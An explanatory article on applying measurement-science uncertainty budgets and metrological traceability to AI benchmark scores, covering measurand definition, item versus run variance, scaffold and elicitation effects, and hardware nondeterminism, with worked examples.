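# Measurement uncertainty budgets and metrological traceability for AI benchmark scores

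## What uncertainty budgets and traceability chains are

Metrologists, who study measurement, expect anyone who reports a number to provide an uncertainty budget and metrological traceability. An uncertainty budget is a table that lists every source of uncertainty in the number, the size of each, how someone estimated that size, and the total. Metrological traceability is a documented chain of calibrations that links the number to a shared reference, as a chain of weights links a shop scale to the kilogram. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI systems. People often report the score alone or with an error bar that covers only one of several sources of uncertainty.

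### The GUM procedure

The rules for the budget come from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, recognized that laboratories had no common way of stating uncertainty and asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to find one. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. Of the 21 that had answered by early 1979, almost all wanted an agreed procedure, but they disagreed on what it should be. A working group settled the principles in 1980, and the full guide followed in the 1990s. Its main text today is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected edition of the 1995 version. The 2008 edition was published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which has eight international organizations as members.

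Error is the difference between a result and the true value, so nobody can know it exactly without already knowing the true value. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the guide, describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value "that remains after making a measurement". A result can be very close to the true value by luck and still have a large uncertainty.

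The procedure starts with the measurand, the quantity that the measurement is meant to determine. The person measuring has to state it precisely enough that somebody else could measure the same thing; whatever vagueness remains is a source of uncertainty in its own right. Next comes a measurement model, an equation that gives the result as a function of everything it depends on:

y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

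Here y is the estimate of the measurand and the x's are inputs such as instrument readings, values from certificates, and corrections. Any quantity that could add appreciably to the uncertainty belongs in the model, even if its best estimate is zero. JCGM lists possible sources of uncertainty, including a sample that does not represent the measurand, poorly known conditions, inexact reference values, assumptions built into the method, and variation between repeated readings.

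Each input then gets a standard uncertainty, which is its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation calculates this statistically from repeated observations. If n independent readings have standard deviation s, their mean has a standard uncertainty of s/√n. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as certificates, handbooks, earlier data or judgement. If a certificate gives an uncertainty of 240 µg at three standard deviations, the standard uncertainty is 80 µg. If only the limits ±a are known, treating every value between them as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3.

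According to JCGM, the labels Type A and Type B describe only how the evaluator obtained an uncertainty figure. They don't correspond to random and systematic causes, and Type A figures aren't necessarily more reliable. A standard deviation from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24 per cent, so a well-informed Type B judgement can be just as reliable. An evaluator can also mistakenly count an effect twice. For example, if the room temperature drifted while the operator took the readings, their scatter already includes the effect of the drift, and a separate Type B entry would add it again.

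The law of propagation of uncertainty combines the inputs:

u_c²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum runs over all the inputs, and the second over all pairs with i < j. The combined standard uncertainty, u_c(y), is the square root of the total. Each sensitivity coefficient cᵢ is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the change in y per unit change in xᵢ. One can calculate it from the equation or find it by experiment, changing one input while holding the others fixed. The covariance of two inputs, u(xᵢ, xⱼ), is zero when they are independent.

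Leaving out the covariance can make the combined uncertainty much too small. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so their uncertainties add up to 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm, less than a third of the correct figure.

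The formula treats f as linear over the range of the uncertainties. When f curves too much for that, a computer can use the Monte Carlo method instead, drawing the inputs at random from their distributions many times and recording the spread of the results. JCGM covers this method in separate documents.

When people need an interval, they multiply the combined standard uncertainty u_c(y) by a coverage factor k to get the expanded uncertainty, U = k·u_c(y), which adds no new information. If the distribution is roughly normal and rests on enough data, k = 2 gives an interval with about 95 per cent coverage and k = 3 about 99 per cent. Whoever reports U must also state k so that others can recover the standard uncertainty and use it in another budget.

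### A weighing, worked through

Suppose a laboratory weighs an aluminium object of about 100 g. The numbers are invented. The model is

m = r + c + b

where r is the mean of repeated readings, c the correction on the balance's calibration certificate, and b a correction for air buoyancy, the slight lift that air gives to anything in it.

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of the variance |
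|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat readings | Type A: nine readings with standard deviation 0.9 mg, divided by √9 | 0.3 mg | 64% |
| Calibration certificate | Type B: certificate gives 0.4 mg at k = 2 | 0.2 mg | 29% |
| Air buoyancy | Type B: correction good to ±0.17 mg, divided by √3 | 0.1 mg | 7% |
| Combined | Root of the sum of squares | 0.37 mg | 100% |

All three sensitivity coefficients are 1 and the inputs are independent, so the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = √0.14, or 0.374 mg. The expanded uncertainty at k = 2 is twice that, or 0.75 mg.

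Because the components add as squares, the largest one dominates. Removing the buoyancy entry would only reduce the total to 0.36 mg, while taking 36 readings instead of nine would halve the largest entry and reduce the total to 0.27 mg. No number of readings can bring the total below 0.22 mg, because repeating the weighing doesn't change the certificate and buoyancy entries.

The buoyancy entry concerns a systematic effect, one that shifts every reading in the same direction. Aluminium takes up about three times the volume of the same mass of steel, so the air lifts the object more than it lifted the steel weights that set the balance's scale. For 100 g, the reading is about 29 mg too low. A laboratory that recognizes such an effect corrects for it, here by adding 29 mg. The budget then includes the uncertainty of that correction, which is 0.1 mg because the density of the air is not known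 exactly. JCGM advises against skipping the correction and widening the stated uncertainty to cover the effect, except in very special circumstances.

An uncertainty budget can include only effects that someone has recognized. A laboratory that did not know about buoyancy would have calculated an uncertainty of 0.36 mg for a result that was wrong by 29 mg. JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognized systematic effect contributes to the error but cannot be included in the uncertainty. Measures of uncertainty also do not cover blunders, such as a miscopied digit.

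### The chain from the balance to the kilogram

Both the 0.2 mg on the certificate and the milligram itself came from outside the laboratory. Someone had calibrated the balance, which means establishing how its readings relate to the values of known weights, with uncertainties. (Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" for how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.) The known weights, which also had to be calibrated, are measurement standards: objects, systems or procedures that realize a quantity with a stated value and uncertainty.

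JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) defines *metrological traceability* (entry 2.41) as a property of a measurement result. A result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference and every calibration in the chain contributes to its uncertainty. The reference can be a unit, a measurement procedure or a measurement standard, subject to conditions that matter a good deal when there is no unit such as the kilogram to refer to.

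In rough outline, the balance's chain starts with the working weights that a calibration company used to calibrate it. The company checks those weights against a reference weight kept for the purpose, and from time to time sends the reference weight to a national institute. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes these lower links for the instrument companies it serves, whose standards come back with a report on the measured value and its uncertainty.

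The institute's own weights are traceable to primary mass standards, whose masses are determined directly from the definition of the kilogram. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by fixing the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, at exactly 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021) describes two ways to determine an object's mass from this constant. A Kibble balance compares the object's weight with the force on a current-carrying coil in a magnetic field, and the experimenters measure current and voltage in terms of quantum effects that involve the Planck constant. In the other method, experimenters measure the volume of a nearly perfect silicon sphere and the spacing of the atoms in the crystal, calculate the number of atoms, and multiply by the mass of one.

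Even at the top, a traceability chain depends partly on agreement among people. BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains that the best experiments disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties, so the kilogram would have varied slightly depending on which institute realized it. Institutes therefore use a consensus value. Ten of them took part in the latest comparison, according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025). BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) puts the average of the last three comparisons at 15 µg below the old kilogram, which a metal cylinder defined until 2019. The previous adjustment was 7 µg, and the responsible task group limited the change to 5 µg for stability. The adjustment in force since 1 March 2026 is therefore 12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, which is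 large enough to bring the best experiments into agreement.

For a 100 g object, 20 µg per kilogram is 2 µg, a hundredth of the 0.2 mg on the balance's certificate. Each link in the traceability chain adds its own uncertainty, and the lower links contribute nearly all of the 0.2 mg.

Possolo, Bruce and Watters state in *Metrological Traceability*, a collection of NIST's answers to frequent questions, that only results are traceable, although people often apply the term to instruments and laboratories. Owning a balance that NIST calibrated is not enough to make a result traceable. For each link in the traceability chain, somebody has to document the property measured, the measuring system, the result with its uncertainty, the reference, and a programme of checks on the system and the reference. The provider of a result must support the claim of traceability, and the user must judge whether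 that claim is valid.

The notes to the VIM entry require the specification of the reference to include a date, because a reference can change. For the kilogram, a certificate from February 2026 refers to a very slightly different mass scale from one issued in April. When the measurement model has several inputs, each should be traceable, so the chain branches. The effort spent on tracing each input should be proportional to its contribution to the result. The weighing needs a thermometer and a barometer to determine the density of the air, for example, but ordinary ones will do. The notes also distinguish metrological traceability from the everyday sense of the word, which is the recorded history of a sample or document. A complete log of which software produced a benchmark score provides traceability in the everyday sense.

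According to the fifth note, traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that nobody made a mistake. A bathroom scale with an uncertainty of 1 kg can give traceable results, but they are useless for measuring out a medicine. Traceability also depends on the uncertainty budgets along the chain, because each link passes its uncertainty to the next. JCGM warns that leaving out a significant source of uncertainty can break the chain.

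### How a benchmark run produces a score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer's engineers, defines most of the parts of a benchmark run, though names vary between groups. A benchmark consists of items, which are single questions or tasks with criteria for success (Anthropic's word is "task"). In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, an item is a reported problem in a popular Python project. A prompt presents the item to the model. A scaffold, or agent harness, is software that gives the model its instructions, tools and a loop to work in. The model then produces an answer or a long series of actions. Elicitation is the work that evaluators put into prompts, tools, computing budget or further training so that a model shows what it can do.

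A grader marks the output. It can be a program, a person or another language model, which is then also called a judge. For SWE-bench Verified, a program runs the project's tests, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Graders may check what the model wrote or the resulting state of the environment, and the two can differ. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

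One attempt at an item with settings held fixed is a run (a "trial" in Anthropic's guide). A model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often make several. With n items and m runs of each, and a mark s of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score is the average:

score = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

This formula leaves out the prompt, the scaffold and the grader, although every mark depends on them. Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. The average is therefore incomplete as a measurement model, just as m = r would have been for the weighing, because m = r includes the reading but omits the certificate and the air.

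### Benchmarks as instruments

The idea of treating a benchmark explicitly as a measuring instrument goes back to Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo's *Metrology for AI* (2019). They argued that AI researchers routinely compared two systems on a dataset without asking whether it could detect the difference between them, though nobody reports a length without considering what the ruler can resolve. They proposed that each benchmark should come with a stated precision (how closely repeated measurements agree) and resolution (the smallest change it can detect). They presented this as a first step and knew of no earlier work that had characterized human-labelled datasets in this way.

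Their test case was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10, with at least 13 raters for each pair. Researchers score a system by how well its ranking of the pairs correlates with the ranking by average human rating. The averages hide a lot of disagreement. For a typical pair, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. For "precedent" and "antecedent" it was 3.0, with some raters judging the words nearly identical and others seeing no similarity at all.

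To find the resolution, Welty and colleagues built a second instrument. They showed new raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more alike, or whether both were equally alike. The new judgements agreed with the old averages 95 per cent of the time only where the averages were at least 1.8 points apart. About 46 per cent of the distances between pairs in WS353 are smaller than that. Much of the ranking that systems have to reproduce could therefore just as well be in a different order.

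They then recomputed the scores of four published systems, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, against each rater separately. The scores varied so much from rater to rater that no two systems differed significantly (p-values between 0.19 and 0.72), and the group concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four systems. They also had the whole set rated again twice. The best system's score fell from 0.84 to 0.75 and then to 0.67, below the worst system's original score. Some of the change came from the passage of time. The pair "Arafat" and "peace", for example, dropped from 6.7 points to 1.2 in the first repeat.

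The verdict on the four systems is probably too harsh. The published test statistics fit a calculation that treats the raters for each system as a separate sample, but the same people rated all four. A rater with unusual views is likely to lower every system's score, and this shared variation largely cancels in the difference between two scores. In the propagation formula, the sensitivity coefficients for a difference are +1 and −1, so a positive covariance reduces the total uncertainty. The systems also ranked in the same order in all three rounds of ratings, with a gap of about 0.10 between best and worst each time. A single system's score is much less stable, since it dropped by 0.17 between the original ratings and the second repeat although the system was unchanged.

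## Stating what a benchmark score measures

The same data can support one claim well and another badly, as with the four systems' ranking on WS353 and their individual scores. Anyone calculating an uncertainty therefore has to decide first which claim the number should support.

In the GUM procedure, stating what a score measures means specifying the measurand, and the detail needed depends on the accuracy required. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. Someone who wants its length to the nearest millimetre can ignore the temperature. For the nearest micrometre, the specification has to include the temperature, because the bar grows by roughly 12 µm per degree, as well as the air pressure and perhaps the position of the supports.

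An evaluator who reports a pass rate of 70 per cent needs to state which questions, prompts and software the rate describes. Otherwise, nobody can tell which variations to include in its uncertainty.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluators often report a single accuracy figure, the share of correct outputs. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report also known as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that this figure can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. If pᵢ is the chance that the model passes item i on any one run, then

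benchmark accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

generalized accuracy = E[pᵢ]

The sum runs over the n items in the benchmark, and E is the average over the whole population of items. The ordinary average score is a reasonable estimate of both quantities, but its uncertainty differs between them.

If a model always gives the same answer to a given question, gets 80 out of 100 questions right and is marked correctly, its benchmark accuracy is 80 per cent with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 100 questions from the same source would have given a somewhat different score. The standard uncertainty of the generalized accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points.

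Now suppose a second model of this kind gets 76 right. The two models disagree on 20 questions, with the first right on 12 of them and the second on 8. The first model is certainly better on these 100 questions. For the wider population of questions, the 4-point difference has a standard uncertainty of about 4.5 points, so the second model could easily be better.

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

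The study also shows that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy. For the model that never changes its answers, it would give an uncertainty of 4 points instead of zero. Extra runs per question can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy. A mixed model (a regression that also estimates each question's difficulty) can narrow them further but requires more assumptions.

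Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show that results with the same average score can vary in different ways. A subset of the tested models averaged roughly 83 per cent on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their performance varied more from one question to another. With equal numbers of questions and runs on both tasks, the penguin score would therefore be a more precise measure of performance on its own questions but a less precise measure of performance on new ones.

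NIST leaves the choice of quantity to the evaluator. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a company whose 50 test items are the same jobs it wants to automate. Most people who quote a score want to make a claim about questions outside the benchmark, so they need generalized accuracy and have to explain which questions count as "similar". On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, so generalized accuracy depends on the share of chemistry questions in the assumed population. Specifying the population by difficulty is even harder, because the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

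### Scaffold, effort and model version

Items are only one of the things that can vary. In metrology, anything other than the measurand that affects the result is an influence quantity. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) describes two ways to deal with one. For example, temperature affects the length of a metal rod. We can leave temperature out of the definition and accept a larger uncertainty, or define the measurand as "length at 20 °C". The second option can give a smaller uncertainty, but it requires measuring the temperature and correcting for any departure from 20 °C.

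An evaluator can likewise specify the scaffold or leave it open. If the score is defined as "pass rate with this scaffold", its uncertainty excludes differences between scaffolds, and the evaluator has to record the scaffold's version, tools and time limits so that others can reproduce the result. The uncertainty of "pass rate of the model" has to include the spread of results across scaffolds. The first result is more precise, but it is of little help to a customer who will run the model in different software.

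Evaluators also have to choose between measuring a model's typical performance and its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which ten governments (counting the European Union as one) cooperate on evaluation methods, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document recommends that evaluators always mark different models' outputs in the same way, but that they decide whether to give the models the same prompts and settings based on the purpose of the evaluation. If a prompt suits a model badly, the resulting score is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

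The rule for combining runs changes the measurand. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of passing each item on each run, and the evaluator makes five runs. The expected score is 70 per cent if the evaluator averages over runs, 84 per cent if an item counts as passed when most of its runs succeed, and 99.8 per cent if one success is enough. The last rule suits a user who can easily check answers and discard the bad ones, but it greatly overstates the chance of success for a user who gets one attempt.

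The model may also change. Repeated measurements should agree if the object stays the same, but *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) points out that AI systems can shift internally in ways an observer cannot see directly. Different companies may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some store its weights at lower precision to save memory. An evaluator can define the measurand as the pass rate of one version from one provider on one date. This keeps later changes out of the uncertainty, but the result may soon be out of date. If the measurand is instead the performance of a service over a year, the uncertainty includes changes during that year.

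### Definitional uncertainty

Every definition of a measurand leaves some details unspecified. JCGM's vocabulary defines definitional uncertainty as the component of measurement uncertainty "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition ...". Suppose someone measures the thickness of a metal sheet with a micrometer and gets slightly different readings at different places. Every reading fits the definition "thickness of the sheet", because the definition doesn't specify a place. This variation sets a minimum uncertainty that only a fuller definition can reduce, however good the micrometer is. JCGM warns that for this reason two laboratories may get different results for what seems to be the same quantity.

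"Pass rate on these items under this protocol" is a fairly precise description of what was measured if the protocol is detailed, but "reasoning ability" is much vaguer. According to *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), broad concepts such as reasoning have several reasonable definitions, which differ between contexts and groups of people. It is also unclear how to quantify the resulting uncertainty. Thickness readings from different places on a sheet of material are all in millimetres, so their spread is meaningful. But if a model passes 90 per cent of one reasoning benchmark and 40 per cent of another, the second may have harder items, so the 50-point gap does not measure how vague "reasoning ability" is.

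One option is to define the ability by the test, so that reasoning ability is whatever a given benchmark measures. Perrier comes close to this when he argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations people choose. Mari discusses the same approach for the diameter of a drilled hole that is not perfectly round. If the operation defines the diameter, then a hole measured in different directions has several diameters, and the differences between them are not uncertainty. Most people reject this because they want "diameter" to keep one meaning from one measurement to the next. People who talk about reasoning ability likewise expect it to carry over from one benchmark to another.

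Mari's solution is to choose a definition that serves a purpose. For a piston that has to fit into a cylinder, an engineer can define the cylinder's diameter as its narrowest width and the piston's as its widest. The piston fits if the cylinder's diameter is larger. These definitions are conventions, but the engineer can test whether the piston fits. For a benchmark, the corresponding step is to start from the decision the score will inform. A company choosing a model for its own software needs the pass rate with that software, while a regulator worried about misuse needs to know what a determined user could get the model to do.

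### Where the definition goes missing

Social scientists have long measured disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from political science that has four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which connects the term to things that people can observe.
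3. The measurement instruments are the procedures that put this definition into practice, such as guidelines for annotators and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the numbers that result.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. At the first level, this could mean almost anything offensive about anybody. At the second, they choose specific groups and linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. They then decide who will do the counting and with what instructions. People who know the subject but not the software can criticize the second-level definition, for example if the list of patterns omits common slurs.

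Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often seem to jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes, define stereotypes only broadly. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding, for example on whether a factually true generalization can be a stereotype. Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning do somewhat better, since their descriptions usually indicate whether scores depend on the final answer or on the steps. But they start from different ideas of mathematical reasoning. The description of MATH refers to "problem-solving abilities" and that of FrontierMath to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research, and neither benchmark has a full definition that connects the idea to the scores.

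*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that 78.2 per cent define the phenomenon they are meant to measure. For 47.8 per cent, however, the phenomenon has no agreed definition, so a different team could reasonably have built a different test under the same name. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a little under half also reported no argument or evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

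The measurand is mostly the systematized concept, but it also includes the population to which the result applies, which Wallach and colleagues treat separately. They note that typical use and deliberate attempts to provoke bad output are different populations, so measurements of them have different meanings. An uncertainty budget covers the gap between the score and the measurand as defined, but not the gap between that definition and the background concept. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, describe the usual mismatch, in which the claim is about mathematical reasoning but the benchmark measures accuracy at answering maths problems. An interval of ±3 points around that accuracy does not express the uncertainty of the claim about reasoning.

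### An invented example with three measurands

Suppose an evaluator runs a model five times on each of 400 open-ended items, using one prompt and one scaffold. Another language model grades the 2,000 outputs and passes 1,400, so the observed pass rate is 70 per cent.

Let π(i, q, h) be the chance that the model really solves item i with prompt q and scaffold h, whatever the grader decides. The evaluator used prompt q₀ and scaffold h₀. The 70 per cent could be an estimate of any of three measurands:

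- **A** is accuracy on similar items and prompts with this scaffold: the average of π(i, q, h₀) over items and prompts.
- **B** is the same accuracy across comparable scaffolds: the average of π(i, q, h) over items, prompts and scaffolds.
- **C** is the best performance that elicitation could reach: the highest value, over all prompts and scaffolds, of the average of π(i, q, h) over items.

All three refer to the model version the evaluator tested. "Similar items" are those that the same writers could have produced from the same instructions. C needs further limits, because the best performance depends on how much computing the evaluator allows and whether further training counts. C also assumes one set-up for all the items. Choosing the best set-up for each item separately would define a different measurand, whose value would be at least as high.

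The measurement models share a first step, from the observed pass rate s to T, the accuracy on similar items with exactly the tested prompt and scaffold:

T = s + d_item + d_run + d_grader + d_env + d_sys

Each d is a correction for one source of difference. The first two concern the particular 400 items and the chance variation between runs. Their best estimates are zero, since the items are as likely to be slightly too easy as slightly too hard. The others concern the grader's mistakes, the computing environment, and systematic effects such as items that leaked into the model's training data. The three measurands then follow:

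A = T + d_prompt

B = T + d_prompt + d_scaffold

C = T + g

Here d_prompt is the difference between the average prompt and the tested one, d_scaffold is the further difference between the average scaffold and the tested one, and g is the gain from the best possible elicitation.

| Component | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | yes | yes | yes |
| Variation between runs | yes | yes | yes |
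| Grader | yes | yes | yes |
| Computing environment | yes | yes | yes |
| Systematic effects, such as leaked items | yes | yes | yes |
| Choice of prompt | yes | yes | within g |
| Choice of scaffold | no | yes | within g |
| Gain from elicitation (g) | no | no | yes |

If the quantity being measured is benchmark accuracy with the tested prompt and scaffold, d_item would drop out. The correction for leaked items would also drop out, because a model that has memorized an answer does pass that item.

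C differs from A and B in its best estimate as well as its uncertainty. C takes the maximum over set-ups that include the tested one, so g can't be negative. Since a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, g is at most 30 points if the other corrections are zero. Similarly, someone who measures a steel rod at 23 °C but wants its length at 20 °C has to correct the result, according to JCGM. The evaluator can look up steel's expansion per degree in a handbook, but has to estimate g by looking for better set-ups and judging how much improvement the search has missed.

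Searching for a prompt leaves fewer items for the final score, because an evaluator who tunes prompts on the same items that produce the score may only be fitting the prompts to those items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the items and keeping the other 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. In the example, that leaves 80 to 120 of the 400 items. Scoring on 100 items instead of 400 doubles the standard uncertainty from the choice of items.

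For A and B, the evaluator can use all 400 items, but can estimate from the 2,000 marks only how much results vary between items and between runs. The marks all come from a single prompt, scaffold and grader, so the evaluator needs additional experiments or a Type B evaluation to estimate how much the score would change with others.

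## Uncertainty from the choice of questions and from repeated runs

The 2,000 marks in the invented example come from 400 items with five runs each. The score of 70 per cent could have been different if the writers had produced 400 other items, or if the model had answered the same items differently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first effect data noise and the second prediction noise. Estimating them from the marks is a Type A evaluation.

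### Separating the two variances

Let pᵢ again be the chance that the model passes item i on any one run. The between-item variance σ_b² is the variance of pᵢ over the population of items. The within-item variance σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much a single mark varies around pᵢ. For n items with R runs each, the variance of the mean score is

u² = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nR)

The first term belongs to the correction d_item in the measurement model and the second to d_run. If the measurand is benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed and the first term drops out.

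To estimate the variances, the evaluator calculates p̂ᵢ, the share of runs in which the model passed item i. The average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × R/(R − 1) over all items estimates σ_w². An item with four passes in five runs contributes 0.2, and an item with five passes or none contributes zero. The variance of the p̂ᵢ across items is slightly larger than σ_b² because it includes some variation between runs, so the evaluator subtracts σ_w²/R from it. In the example, σ_w² is 0.082 and the p̂ᵢ have a variance of 0.144, so σ_b² is 0.144 − 0.016 = 0.128.

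The standard uncertainty of generalized accuracy is therefore √(0.128/400 + 0.082/2000) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. For benchmark accuracy it is √(0.082/2000) = 0.0064, or 0.64 points.

A common mistake is to treat the 2,000 marks as independent. That gives √(0.7 × 0.3/2000), or 1.0 points, which is about half the correct figure for generalized accuracy and 1.6 times the correct figure for benchmark accuracy. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. Intervals that treated all marks as independent were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

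### Why more runs soon stop helping

Extra runs reduce only the second term of the formula. With the variances from the example and 400 items, the standard uncertainties in percentage points are:

| Runs per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | 0 |

Running 2,000 different items once each would take the same number of runs as the example and would reduce the uncertainty of generalized accuracy to 1.0 points.

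Repeating runs can reduce the variance of a single run by a factor of at most 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which is 1.64 in the example. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 1.34 for their models, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71. Repetition could therefore narrow the interval for a typical model by at most 14 per cent. The reduction was small because the models had the same result on all five runs for about 80 per cent of the problems. These measurements used one fairly low randomness setting, and other settings could give different results.

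Agents that work through many steps seem to vary more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per set-up. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on average, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. This implies a within-item variance of about 0.11, half of the total, so averaging over unlimited runs could halve the variance of its score.

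Repetition also makes sense when new items are expensive. If writing and checking an item costs c_item and one run costs c_run, the number of runs per item that gives the lowest uncertainty for generalized accuracy on a fixed budget is, according to Zhou and colleagues,

R = √(σ_w² c_item / (σ_b² c_run))

In the example, five runs are the best choice if an item costs about 39 times as much as a run. Sometimes no more items are available. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that in autumn 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of the AIME25 mathematics competition ten times but the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once. If the competition problems varied as much as the items in the example, ten runs would reduce the uncertainty of generalized accuracy from 8.4 points to 6.7. Treating the 300 marks as independent would understate this uncertainty as 2.6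 points.

Evaluators should run at least some items twice, even if they expect little gain in precision. With one run per item, they cannot separate the variance between items from the variance between runs, so the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy remains unknown.

### Runs that differ at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing at random from the probable ones. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in principle every run gives the same answer and σ_w² is zero.

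In practice, answers often still differ between runs, even with settings meant to prevent it. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked six models questions about compass directions, using one set of 100 questions and another of 5,760. They repeated each set up to 30 times, first with default settings and then at temperature zero with a fixed random seed where the service allowed one. No combination of settings made all the models repeatable. A small Llama 3 model, the only one run on a local computer rather than in the cloud, always gave the same answers once the seed was fixed.

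The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" was more probable than "have" in one answer (49.75 to 43.91 per cent) but slightly less probable in another (46.64 to 46.65 per cent).

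Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 hardware configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests handled at once). With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the configurations. Marking each problem right or wrong by coin toss would give about the same standard deviation. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500, but 32-bit arithmetic doubles the memory and time needed.

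Engineers have since found more efficient remedies. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software from Thinking Machines Lab that makes results independent of batch size on a given type of processor, but makes matrix multiplication about 20 per cent slower. The paper's system, ReproFuse, also gives identical results across processor types.

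Where this variation belongs in an uncertainty budget depends on who controls the hardware. On a cloud service, the batch size changes with other customers' traffic, so repeated runs include at least part of this variation. An evaluator who repeats a test on one unchanging machine may see no variation, and has to include the effect of using other machines in the budget entry for the computing environment.

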